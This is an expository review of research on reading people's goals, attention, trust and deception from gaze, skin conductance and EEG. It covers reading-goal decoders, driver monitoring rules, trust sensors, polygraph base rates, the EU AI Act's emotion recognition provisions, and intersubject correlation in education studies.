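Headsets need more certainty, because a wrong selection may open a file or send a message. People look at many things they do not want to select, so treating every look as a command makes a system unusable, as designers of gaze interfaces have known since the 1980s and 1990s. Apple's Vision Pro headset addresses this by having the user look at a button to indicate it and pinch two fingers together to press it.

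### Decoding a reader's goal

The OneStop recordings, in which half of the readers saw the question before the paragraph, allow a similar test for reading. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* describes 12 models that use one person's gaze over one paragraph to predict whether that person was looking for the answer to a known question or reading for general comprehension. The best model was right 90.3 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, and 88.2 percent of the time when both the reader and the text were new.

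Several features of the test make this result convincing. Sixty people read each paragraph in each of the two ways, so the text alone contains no hint of the answer. Reading speed is a more plausible explanation, because people who know the question read faster, but a model that used only time per word scored 59.0 percent. The model could also have recognised individual readers, since each read in only one of the two ways. Some of the weaker models probably did this to some extent. One scored 71.5 percent for readers in its training data and 61.0 percent for new ones, but the best model showed no such drop.

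That model, RoBERTa-Eye-F, combines the text with each fixation in order. It comes from the comprehension study by Shubi and colleagues, in which every gaze model scored below 60 percent overall. The recordings and type of model are the same in both cases, so gaze over a paragraph evidently contains much more information about why someone is reading than about whether they have understood.

The model was also right 77.6 percent of the time after only the first 5 percent of the fixations, or about 1.5 seconds, and 84.9 percent of the time at the halfway point. In most paragraphs, a reader could hardly have reached the relevant passage in 1.5 seconds, so the model must have detected a general way of reading rather than a successful search. It was more likely to misclassify people as searching if they read quickly for general comprehension, which would matter in practice.

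In *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025) attempted a harder task, which was to determine which question a reader had seen, using only readers who had seen one in advance. Two of each paragraph's three questions concern the same passage, which averages 32 of the paragraph's 109 words, and the third concerns a different passage.

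The best model, again one that processes fixations in order, picked the right question out of three 49.3 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing. It did about as well on new texts. It was better at finding the passage than the question. When Hadar and colleagues counted any question about the right passage as correct, the model scored 70.9 percent. Guessing would score 55 percent on this measure, because two of the three questions share a passage, so a random pick lands on the right passage with probability (1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3), or 5/9. When the model only had to choose between the two questions about the same passage, it scored 57.3 percent, against 50 percent for guessing.

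Two simple methods that compared the time spent on each word with the meaning of each question did little or no better than guessing, because one person's reading times over one paragraph are too noisy. The successful model relied mainly on the order in which the reader looked at the words. It did best with readers who hurried through the irrelevant parts and slowed down at the relevant passage, and somewhat better with those who went on to answer correctly. A tool meant to help people who cannot find what they need on a website would therefore be least accurate for those people.

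Hadar and colleagues also asked language models to write the reader's question from the text and a list of fixations, without giving them options. For new readers of texts seen in training, the fine-tuned models produced questions closer to the true one than models without gaze did. But the models had also seen the three possible questions in training, so they could partly choose among remembered options. On new texts, performance fell sharply. Gaze still improved most of the scores, but the generated questions were further from the true question in wording and meaning than a different human-written question about the same passage was.

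### Why some goals are easier to decode

Accuracies are hard to compare when the number of options differs. A common solution is to calculate how much information the decoder's output carries. If there are *k* equally likely options, the decoder is right with probability *a*, and its errors fall evenly on the wrong options, the information in bits is

log₂ *k* + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂ [(1 − *a*) ÷ (*k* − 1)]

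One bit of information is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The figures in the table are approximate because the errors in these studies are not evenly distributed.

| What the decoder had to identify | Options | Accuracy (%) | Guessing (%) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task, Greene's photographs (Borji and Itti) | 4 | 34.1 | 25 | 0.03 |
| Task, 15 scenes (Borji and Itti) | 7 | 24.2 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
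| Task, one painting (Fačevicová and colleagues) | 7 | 51.7 | 14.3 | 0.56 |
| Next ingredient (Huang and colleagues) | 9–23 | 76 | 4–11 | 1.7–2.7 |
| Searching or ordinary reading (*Decoding Reading Goals*) | 2 | 90.3 | 50 | 0.54 |
| Which question (Hadar and colleagues) | 3 | 49.3 | 33 | 0.08 |

High accuracy is easier to reach when a decoder chooses from a short list, because the list excludes most wrong answers in advance. A decoder needs one bit of information to always choose correctly between two reading goals, and almost nine bits to do so among OneStop's 486 questions without knowing the paragraph. For an unrestricted question, the number of bits needed has no fixed limit. In real use, a reading app would not have a list of three candidate questions, so 49 percent accuracy on such a list is weak evidence of how well the app could work out what a person wants to know.

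But the longest list in the table goes with the most information, so length cannot be the whole explanation. Each ingredient had its own place on the table, and a customer who wanted it usually had to look there. By contrast, readers look at the same place to answer two questions about the same sentence. Their gaze may then differ only in subtler ways, such as which word they return to, or it may not differ at all.

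Broad goals are also easier to detect from gaze because they affect everything a person does. Someone looking for an answer reads the whole paragraph differently, so evidence accumulates over about 24 seconds, much as it does for dyslexia, while the particular question mainly affects how they read one passage. There is also far more training data for broad goals. OneStop has more than 9,700 recordings of each way of reading but only 20 readers for each question, and there are none for a question about a new text.

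### Looking without noticing

Many applications depend on inferring that a person who has looked at something is aware of it. This inference fails quite often, even among experts.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules, small round growths that can be cancerous. A CT scan is a stack of images, and the radiologists scrolled through it while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over several images. Twenty of the radiologists (83 percent) did not report seeing it, though 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

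All of the radiologists could see the gorilla when the researchers showed them the image afterwards, so poor visibility does not explain why 20 of them missed it. They were searching for small white spots, and a large dark shape did not match. The test is artificial, since a radiologist has no reason to expect a gorilla and no patient suffers if it goes unreported. But it shows that a person can fixate on a large, clear object without noticing it. Software that marked every fixated region of a scan as checked would have marked the gorilla as checked for at least 12 of the 20 who missed it.

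*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a more dangerous version of the problem in cars. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance very reliably. After about 30 minutes of uneventful driving, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. The automation did not respond, so the driver had to brake or steer. Some drivers received reminders whenever they looked away or took their hands off the wheel, and some were explicitly told about the system's limits.

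The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but in the groups with a reported crash rate, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to expectation. After half an hour in which the car had handled everything, these drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand soon enough that they had to act. The radiologists, by contrast, did not notice the object at all, but an eye tracker would record much the same thing in both cases.

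If nearly all drivers are looking at the road, both those who would crash and those who would brake, then gaze at the road cannot distinguish the two groups, and its Bayes factor is close to 1. Looking away is much better evidence, because a driver looking at a phone cannot see an obstacle ahead. A camera is therefore fairly good at detecting one cause of crashes but nearly useless for confirming that a driver is ready to take over.

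Current rules for driver monitoring rely on the inference that works, which is that a driver who looks away from the road for too long is distracted. The European Union has required an advanced driver distraction warning in new types of car since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The system must warn a driver whose gaze stays too long on an area mainly below the windscreen, roughly where someone would hold a phone. The limit is 6 seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 kilometres an hour, and 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. A separate rule requires a drowsiness warning, which carmakers may base on steering instead of a camera. The reference label for drowsiness is people's own rating of their sleepiness on a nine-point scale.

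UN Regulation No. 171 covers cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises, as in Victor and colleagues' experiments. It requires the system to check that the driver remains engaged, and to prompt a driver who has looked away from the road for about five seconds. These rules do not require the system to measure whether the driver has noticed a particular hazard or expects to have to deal with it. The 21 drivers in those experiments who crashed while looking at the object would all have passed a gaze-direction check at that moment.

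Gaze measured over a longer period may be more informative. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) examined how the test-track drivers had behaved before the obstacle appeared. Those who later crashed tended to have looked at the road unusually little, stared unusually fixedly at its centre, or been slow to look up after a reminder. A rule that measures only time spent looking ahead would count the fixed stare as good attention. The finding is based on only a few crashes, all on a test track after the same half hour of driving, so it would need testing on new drivers and ordinary roads before a car could use it to decide who is fit to supervise.

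## Skin conductance as a sign of trust and of deception

The test-track drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle had come to expect the car to avoid it. Gaze direction did not reveal that expectation, so some researchers have tried to measure people's trust in machines through signals that are not under deliberate control, mainly skin conductance and EEG. Police and security agencies have used skin conductance for much longer, in polygraph tests for lying. Both uses are difficult because sweat glands respond to almost anything that matters to a person.

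### From nerve to sweat gland

Researchers usually attach two electrodes to the fingers or palm, where sweat glands are dense and respond strongly to mental events. When something catches a person's attention, brain regions such as the amygdala and hypothalamus send signals down the spinal cord to the sympathetic nerves. These nerves release acetylcholine onto the glands, which push salty sweat up their ducts. The dry outer layer of skin conducts electricity poorly, so each filled duct gives the current another path. A device applies a small voltage across the electrodes and records the rise in current.

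The nerve fibres that trigger sweating lack an insulating sheath and carry impulses at only about a metre a second, and the sweat ducts then take time to fill. A skin conductance response therefore starts one to three seconds after the event, takes another one to three seconds to peak, and fades over several more.

The heart receives sympathetic nerves, which speed it up, and parasympathetic nerves, which slow it down, but sweat glands receive only sympathetic nerves. A skin conductance response has a size and a timing, but no feature that shows whether the event was pleasant or threatening, because every brain region involved acts through the same final nerves. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* lists skin conductance among the measures that follow arousal more closely than pleasantness.

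Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, tested whether emotions have distinct bodily patterns. They pooled 202 laboratory studies, with 8,443 adults in all, in which researchers induced an emotion, for example with a film, and measured the body's response. On the classical view, each emotion has its own pattern, like a fingerprint. On the rival view, which the senior author Lisa Feldman Barrett has long defended, the body prepares for whatever the person is about to do, so the bodily response of someone who shouts in anger will differ from that of someone who freezes in anger.

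Skin conductance responses rose by similar amounts in all five emotions. In standard deviations, the average rise was 0.61 for fear, 0.50 for happiness, 0.48 for disgust, and 0.45 for both anger and sadness, compared with 0.15 for neutral material. If individual responses are equally spread around these averages, a random response to fear would exceed a random response to happiness only about 53 percent of the time, and a random response to neutral material about 63 percent.

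Adding other measures, such as heart rate, blood pressure and breathing, helped only a little. A classifier that used them together chose the correct category out of six 31.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for random guessing. This comparison may make the classifier look better than it was, because 39 percent of the effect sizes in the database were for anger, and a program that always answered "anger" might have done as well. However, the classifier used study averages, and an algorithm had filled in more than half of the values, so complete recordings from individuals could contain patterns that it missed.

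Defenders of the classical view object that emotions induced in a laboratory are too weak to produce the true pattern. Siegel and colleagues found that the induction method explained little of the variation, but no laboratory method is likely to match a real threat.

### Trust, reliance and workload

In John Lee and Katrina See's widely used 2004 definition, trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the agent act. The two often go together, but a busy person may rely on a machine they distrust, and a person who enjoys driving may switch off a driving system they trust completely.

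The mental load of a task also affects both reliance and sweating. *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (Akash, Hu and colleagues, 2018) cites a text-chat experiment in which trust and mental load each had a significant effect on average skin conductance. A change in conductance during a conversation could therefore reflect a change in either trust or mental load.

Engineers mostly want to know whether trust is calibrated, meaning it matches what the machine can do. People will supervise a machine too little if they trust it too much, and will give up its benefits if they don't trust it enough. In principle, a machine that could detect either problem could explain its actions or prompt the user to pay more attention.

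*An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference* (2025) gives the usual case for measuring trust continuously instead of with questionnaires. Filling in a questionnaire during a task interrupts it, which may change the person's trust or even be dangerous. A questionnaire at the end gives one overall rating and may miss the moment when trust collapsed. Researchers can record behaviour continuously, but measures such as how often a driver takes the wheel don't apply to many other tasks. The paper argues that EEG should carry over between tasks more easily, although its experiment included only one task.

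### A trust sensor trained on the machine's reliability

Akash and colleagues built what they describe as the first real-time trust sensor based on bodily signals. They asked people to imagine driving a car with a sensor that reported either an obstacle or a clear road. On each trial, participants pressed "trust" or "distrust" and then learned whether they had been right. The car's sensor was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another. The order of the blocks varied between participants. The analysis covered these two blocks, which made up the first 40 trials, for 45 people.

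The researchers labelled every recording from the reliable block "trust" and every recording from the faulty block "distrust". They ignored which button the person had pressed because someone may press "trust" while still having doubts. A separate online experiment with several hundred people had also confirmed that participants trusted the sensor more in reliable trials on average. But the labels are based on the sensor's reliability, so a participant who distrusted the sensor throughout would still be labelled as trusting it half the time.

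Each recording was a one-second slice taken between the sensor's report and the participant's response. Successive slices overlapped by half a second, giving about 129 per person. The team calculated 147 EEG features and two skin conductance features from each slice. They selected 12 features that worked well across 33 of the participants, including one skin conductance feature. They then trained a separate classifier for each person on these features. Average accuracy was 70.5 percent for the 33 participants and 73.1 percent for the other 12 participants. Selecting features separately for each person raised the average for all 45 to 78.6 percent.

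These scores are probably too high. The team randomly assigned the overlapping slices to training and test sets, so a test slice often shared half its data with a training slice. They also chose each person's best features using the same data they later used for testing.

The order of the blocks is an even bigger problem. Each person had one reliable block and one faulty block, and EEG and skin conductance both drift during a session as people tire and electrodes settle. A classifier could therefore have separated the blocks by detecting whether a slice came early or late in the session. Varying the order between people does not prevent this when each person has their own classifier. The result for the 12 other people does not rule it out either, because their classifiers were also trained on their own recordings. That result shows that the chosen features worked for new people, but it does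 not show whether an already trained classifier would.

Timing is another problem with skin conductance. The response takes at least a second to start, so a slice recorded just after the sensor's report may contain the reaction to the previous trial's feedback. In the faulty block, participants who pressed "trust" were told half the time that they were wrong, so the conductance feature may have reflected annoyance or surprise at a recent mistake.

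### Driving, joysticks and sliders

Ajenaghughrure, Sousa and Lamas (2021), in *Psychophysiological Modelling of Trust in Technology*, compared skin conductance with other signals. Thirty-one people played a driving game in which a self-driving car met obstacles under four levels of risk. Participants could take over with a joystick at any time. The researchers labelled a trial "low trust" if the participant used the joystick and "high trust" otherwise. They trained a decoder for each signal on 80 percent of the trials and tested it on the rest.

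| Signal | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All signals combined | 80.5 | 0.805 |
| EEG | 79.8 | 0.800 |
| Facial muscles | 61.6 | 0.563 |
| Skin conductance | 56.7 | 0.500 |
| Heart (electrocardiogram) | 56.5 | 0.500 |
| Eye tracking | 55.4 | 0.493 |

The skin conductance decoder predicted the same class on every trial, and its accuracy was 56.7 percent only because that class was the more common one. The heart decoder did the same. The short recordings may partly explain the skin conductance result, since each ended four seconds after the obstacle appeared, when a conductance response might barely have peaked. Ajenaghughrure and colleagues suggest that longer recordings could help in tasks with less time pressure.

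The EEG result looks much better, but the decoder was predicting a hand movement. When participants took over, they first moved the joystick after four seconds on average, so many recordings included the movement itself and most of the others probably included preparation for it. The decoder used electrodes above the brain areas that control movement, and some of its features came from a high-frequency band that muscle tension easily contaminates. It may have detected that a person was moving or about to move, which would help predict reliance but would be weak evidence of trust.

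Participants completed a trust questionnaire after each session, and their scores fell in the riskier sessions as joystick use rose. This partly supports the label. However, people have more reason to take over when a crash would be worse, even if they trust the car just as much. The researchers also pooled trials from all participants before splitting them for training and testing, so they did not test the decoders on new people.

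The 2025 network study used participants' own reports to label trust, which is closer to the definition of trust as an attitude. Ten students supervised a simulation of a robot arm placing cubes on a rack in the International Space Station. The robot's accuracy varied between 90 and 30 percent. Participants could move a slider between "no trust" and "complete trust" whenever their trust changed, and each did so between 66 and 281 times in about an hour.

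The researchers compared two ways of predicting the slider's position from 62 EEG electrodes. The older method uses the strength of brain rhythms in each region. The newer one measures how consistently the rhythms at two electrodes stay in step over 0.4 seconds, links the pairs that stay in step, and describes the resulting network, for example by how densely it is connected. With one group of electrodes, the network features reduced the prediction error for all ten people. Across all the groups of electrodes, the reduction was smallest for one person, at 1 to 5 percent, and largest for another, at 55 to 67 percent.

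Each participant had a separate model with 30 predictors chosen from 170. For the participant with 66 reports, that is about one predictor for every two reports, so the model could easily fit accidental patterns. The researchers set aside random reports for testing, so the models were often trained on reports from shortly before and after the test reports. The models did worst for people who moved the slider quickly and by large amounts, though tracking rapid changes is the main reason to use a continuous measure.

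The comparison between two kinds of EEG feature also leaves out an obvious baseline, a model given only the number of cubes the robot has recently misplaced. This might predict trust quite well without any recording from the person. In the experiment by Akash and colleagues, a model given the sensor's error rate would score almost 100 percent, because they used that error rate to define the trust label. A trust sensor is worth having only if it improves on predictions made from the machine's own performance record. The slider is another alternative to EEG, since it gave frequent reports without a questionnaire, although a driver or surgeon might have no hand free to use it.

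Detecting miscalibrated trust is harder than separating high from low trust. A 2025 EEG study that sorted people into over-trust, under-trust and calibrated trust reached a macro-F1 score of 53 to 55 percent. For each class, F1 combines the share of the decoder's classifications that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages the result across classes. Random guessing among three equally common classes would score about 33 percent. A car that acted on such a decoder would often reassure a driver who already trusted the car too much.

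Reviewers have generally been more hopeful than these results justify. *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020) describes the early work with EEG and skin conductance as promising evidence that real-time sensing is possible. A 2020 review by Ajenaghughrure's group found that EEG was the most used signal in the field, but frequent use doesn't show that a signal is accurate. Researchers still have no agreed definition of trust or standard way to measure it, so two decoders with the same score may be detecting different things.

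### Two kinds of polygraph test

A polygraph records skin conductance, breathing and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. No known bodily response occurs only when people lie, so the examiner has to compare responses to different questions.

The comparison-question test is the usual method in the United States. Relevant questions concern the matter under investigation, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?" Comparison questions concern vaguer misdeeds that almost everyone has committed, such as "Have you ever taken something that didn't belong to you?" The examiner encourages the person to deny these too. In theory, an innocent person will worry more about the comparison questions, and a guilty person more about the relevant ones. The examiner scores the difference in response for each pair of questions and adds up the scores. Totals near zero count as inconclusive.

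An innocent person may still respond more strongly to the relevant question, because it contains the accusation that could ruin them. Because skin conductance does not show what caused a response, guilty people can also increase their responses to the comparison questions by biting their tongue or doing mental arithmetic. In a 1994 experiment by Charles Honts and colleagues, about half of the guilty participants beat the test after no more than half an hour of training in such methods.

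The concealed information test, which the psychologist David Lykken introduced in 1959, avoids part of this problem by testing for recognition instead of lying. Suppose a thief took money from a green envelope and the police have kept the colour secret. The examiner asks whether the envelope was white, brown, green, blue or yellow. The thief should respond most strongly to "green", while an innocent person has no reason to respond more to one colour than another.

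An innocent person would respond most strongly to the correct one of five equally plausible options about a fifth of the time. The chance of doing so on at least four of six questions is about 1.7 percent, and on all six it is 1 in 15,625. The innocent person's anxiety matters less because it affects every option equally. But the test works only if the investigators know several details that the culprit noticed and nobody else has heard. It also cannot distinguish a culprit from a witness. Japanese police use it routinely, but most other police forces rarely or never do.

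### Accuracy and base rates

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003), still the best-known independent assessment, found 57 studies that met basic scientific standards. The median AUROC was 0.86 in the laboratory data and 0.89 in seven field studies. The committee concluded that, for people without training in countermeasures, polygraph tests about a specific incident can distinguish lying from truth-telling at rates well above chance but well below perfection. It considered most of the studies weak and expected accuracy to be lower in real use than in these studies.

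There was almost no good research on employee screening, in which the examiner has no particular incident to ask about. The committee used a hypothetical example to show why screening would be difficult even with an accurate test. In the example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and the polygraph has an AUROC of 0.90. If the examiners set the cut-off to catch 80 percent of the spies, 8 spies will fail the test, and so will 1,598 innocent employees. Only about one in 200 people who fail will be a spy.

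Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The test flags 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of innocent employees, so a failed test has a Bayes factor of 5. The odds that an employee is a spy are 1 to 999 before the test and about 1 to 200 after a failed one. If the probability of guilt were already 50 percent after a criminal investigation, a failed test would raise it to 83 percent.

A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss most of the spies. In the committee's example, 39 innocent employees and 2 spies would fail, while 8 spies would pass. An agency that treated a pass as proof of loyalty could be worse off than one that had never tested anybody. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen employees for security.

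Polygraph researchers replied that the test is more accurate than the committee thought. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, reviewed studies of techniques in current use and reported that 87 percent of decisions were correct, not counting the 13 percent of tests that were inconclusive. Honts, Thurber and Handler pooled 138 data sets in 2021 and found a correlation of 0.69 between test results and the truth. Accuracy was higher in studies where participants had more at stake, which the researchers took as a sign that laboratory experiments underestimate accuracy in real cases.

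William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reached the opposite conclusion in a 2019 update of the committee's review, finding that the quality of the research had hardly improved and that the 2003 conclusions still held. One of their main objections is to field studies that use confessions to judge whether the test was right. Examiners usually interrogate people who fail the test, and some of those people then confess. A guilty person who passes is seldom interrogated and seldom confesses, so the error rarely enters the data. The studies therefore contain too many cases in which the test was right.

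The dispute matters more for criminal investigations than for screening. If the association's 87 percent applied equally to guilty and innocent people, the Bayes factor would be about 6.7, and only one in 150 people who failed the committee's hypothetical screening would be a spy. Supporters can better defend screening by arguing that an agency can treat a failed test as a reason for further inquiries instead of a verdict, and that the prospect of a test may deter wrongdoing or prompt admissions. But deterrence and admissions depend on people's belief in the test, so a convincing fake might produce them too. Screening also works better for common offences. If 10 percent of applicants have lied about drug use and the Bayes factor is 5, 36 percent of those who failed would have lied.

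The evidence for the concealed information test is less controversial. Meijer, klein Selle and colleagues pooled studies of the test in 2014 and found that skin conductance separated people with and without the hidden knowledge by 1.55 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.86. That is no higher than the committee's median for polygraph tests in general, but the inference behind it is easier to defend. Skin conductance does better here than in the driving game because the questions leave enough time for each response, and because the examiner chooses options that differ only in whether the person recognises them. However, most of these studies used students who had memorised details in a laboratory, and a real culprit may not have noticed the details being tested, such as the colour of the envelope.

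### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data includes physiological and behavioural characteristics, so the definition can cover skin conductance, EEG and gaze. The Act's preamble lists happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction among its examples, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A camera that detects drowsy drivers is therefore not an emotion recognition system under the Act.

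The Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban mentions only emotions, although the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system also mentions intentions, and it is unclear whether trust or understanding counts as either. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines favour a broad reading. Under the guidelines, using an emotion recognition system to infer students' interest and attention is prohibited, but an examiner may track where students look to detect cheating, because that does not involve inferring an emotion. The Act does not cover systems that exist solely for scientific research.

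Emotion recognition remains legal in most other settings, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Also high-risk are AI systems used as polygraphs or similar tools by police, migration, asylum or border authorities. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the systems work, provide for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not ban AI lie detectors as such, and it does not apply to a polygraph chart that an examiner scores by hand.

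The preamble justifies the restrictions partly by the weakness of the science. It notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person's expression varies. It names limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main shortcomings. Siegel and colleagues' findings support the point about specificity. The trust studies illustrate the point about generalisability, since none of them tested a trained decoder on new people. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and students, which better technology would not remove.

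The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and most of the Act's other rules since 2 August 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026. These other rules include a duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is analysing them, except in some criminal investigations. An amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition and AI polygraphs, until 2 December 2027.

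One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment mostly postponed these demands instead of fixing them. In the meantime, an employer in the EU may not use skin conductance to infer whether staff are angry, but a border authority can use an AI lie detector without having to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

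## Similar brain activity among learners as a measure of understanding

The trust and comprehension decoders described so far learned from labelled examples. Some education researchers instead compare learners with one another. They reason that people following the same lecture will respond to it similarly at the same moments, while people who stop following will each think about something different. If so, a student whose brain activity or eye movements resemble those of the rest of the class is probably following the lecture, and may be understanding it.

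### How intersubject correlation works

Intersubject correlation (ISC) measures this resemblance. Researchers record several people watching the same video, often one at a time, and align the recordings so that each reading belongs to the same moment of the video. They then correlate each person's signal with every other person's. A person's ISC is the average of these correlations:

ISC of person *i* = (sum of *r*ᵢⱼ over all other people *j*) ÷ (*N* − 1)

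Here *N* is the number of people and *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between the signals of persons *i* and *j* over the video. This correlation is 1 if the two signals rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose an eye tracker measures three students' pupils at five moments, in arbitrary units. Ana's readings are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, Ben's are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, and Cara's are 3, 5, 1, 4, 2. Ana's signal correlates with Ben's at 0.8, and Cara's correlates with each of theirs at −0.3. Each student's ISC is the average of their correlations with the other two, so Ana and Ben both have an ISC of (0.8 − 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.25, and Cara has an ISC of −0.3.

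ISC values are often small in practice. Madsen and Parra (2022), in *Cognitive processing of a common stimulus synchronizes brains, hearts, and eyes*, recorded 92 people watching short science videos. Average ISC was 0.39 for pupil size, 0.29 for gaze position, 0.07 for EEG, 0.04 for heart rate and zero for breathing. To check that these values were not due to chance, they shifted each recording by a random amount of time, which preserves the signal but breaks its link to the video. All 92 people had higher EEG values than would be expected from the shifted recordings.

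EEG needs an extra step because each electrode picks up a mixture of sources. Madsen and Parra first looked for weighted combinations of the 64 electrodes that correlated most strongly between people, and then added up the correlations for these combinations. With fMRI, researchers can compare patterns in space instead of changes over time. They average the activity at each point of a brain region over, say, 30 seconds of a lecture, and correlate one student's pattern with the class average. (Connectivity, the usual measure in EEG studies of essay writing, is different because it compares areas within one person's brain.)

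### Three studies of learners

In *Neural engagement with online educational videos predicts learning performance for individual students*, Cohen, Madsen and colleagues (2018) recorded the EEG of two groups watching educational videos. Only one group knew that a test would follow. In both groups, people with higher inter-subject correlation (ISC) remembered more facts. ISC was higher in the group that expected a test, and it also distinguished attentive from inattentive viewing. In a 2022 experiment by Madsen and Parra, EEG similarity correlated with quiz scores at 0.57 among the 43 people with quiz results.

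Eye trackers are cheaper and easier to use than EEG, so Madsen, Júlio and colleagues (2021) tried the same idea with gaze in *Synchronized eye movements predict test scores in online video education*. They compared people watching videos normally with people watching while silently counting backwards in steps of seven. Viewers' gaze was much more similar during normal viewing, and this similarity predicted their scores on recall and comprehension questions. The team reproduced the result with ordinary webcams, in a classroom and with more than 1,000 people at home, and suggested that online courses could adapt to a student's attention in real time. In the 2022 experiment, the correlation between gaze similarity and quiz scores was 0.60.

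Meshulam, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2021), in *Neural alignment predicts learning outcomes in students*, followed 20 Princeton undergraduates through an introductory computer science course. Over five fMRI sessions, each student watched about 197 minutes of lecture videos, roughly a seventh of the course's total. In a sixth session, they watched short recaps and answered 16 exam questions aloud in the scanner, and teaching assistants marked the answers. All the students had scored zero on the same exam before the course, and their final scores ranged from 22 to 76 out of 100. Five experts with computer science degrees took part in the last session only.

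The researchers first tested whether students whose brain activity was more like the class's during the lectures got higher exam scores. They then compared each student's 16 answers to see whether the student's brain activity was closer to that of the class, or to that of the experts, on the questions the student answered better. The table gives the correlations, with asterisks marking those that were not statistically significant.

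| Brain region | Lectures, across students: similarity to class | Exam, within each student: similarity to class | Exam, within each student: similarity to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.75 | 0.16 | −0.06* |
| Angular gyrus | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.10* |
| Precuneus | 0.61 | 0.10* | 0.18 |
| Anterior cingulate | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Early auditory cortex | 0.46 | 0.07* | −0.02* |
| Early visual cortex | 0.41 | 0.11* | 0.12* |
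| Posterior superior temporal gyrus | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Amygdala | 0.29* | 0.06* | −0.03* |

The correlation of 0.75 for the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, is very high. But it is the highest of eight correlations, and with only 20 students the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.90.

### Attention, sensory input and prior knowledge

Similar brain activity could predict test scores without measuring understanding. Students who pay attention to a video respond to it more similarly and also remember more of it. Meshulam and colleagues acknowledge that conscientious students may both watch lectures closely and study hard outside class, which would be enough to produce the correlations in the first column. The exam covered the whole course, most of which the students had not watched in the scanner, so the similarity scores must partly reflect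 what kind of students they were.

Distraction experiments confirm that attention strongly affects EEG similarity. Madsen and Parra (2025) report in *Attentional state, not trait, predicts test performance in video-based learning* that this similarity fell sharply when 60 people counted backwards during a video. They had already seen the video once, so repetition may explain some of the drop.

The same paper tests how much similarity adds to other information about a student. It pools four experiments with 152 people and predicts quiz scores from EEG similarity, grade average, working memory and self-reported symptoms of inattention and hyperactivity. EEG similarity was the strongest predictor. Its test statistic implies a correlation with quiz scores of about 0.37 after controlling for the other measures, so similarity doesn't just reflect general academic ability. But grade average only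 roughly indicates what someone already knows about a video's topic. Madsen and Parra interpret similarity as a measure of attention, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for comprehension.

Everyone watching a video receives the same pictures and sound, so a sudden noise or a fast animation will raise similarity in brain activity across the whole audience. This cannot by itself explain why one viewer scores higher than another, but it makes comparisons between videos, or between moments of one video, unreliable. An entertaining detail unrelated to the lesson may also draw everyone's eyes to the same place.

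Viewers can also take in different things because they look at different parts of the screen. This may be why similarity in early visual cortex predicted exam scores in the computer science course. Eye movements also affect EEG similarity. *Eccentricity Confound in EEG-based Visual Attention Decoding from Gaze-Fixated Neural Tracking* (2026) compares free viewing with viewing while the eyes stay on one spot. Holding the eyes still lowered EEG similarity between people, even though the researchers had filtered out the voltages that eye movements produce. It had a smaller effect on the correlation between each person's EEG and the motion in the video. Some of the EEG similarity in free viewing therefore probably comes from similar eye movements.

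The computer science study controls best for prior knowledge because all the students started with a score of zero. They may still have differed in mathematical background or experience with recorded lectures.

### Replications and failures

Most of the early evidence comes from one laboratory at the City College of New York, and that laboratory has reused some of its recordings. The 2025 paper uses a shared data set, and *The Brain, Body, and Behaviour Dataset*, by Madsen, Kuppa and Parra, credits three of the data set's experiments to the 2021 gaze study.

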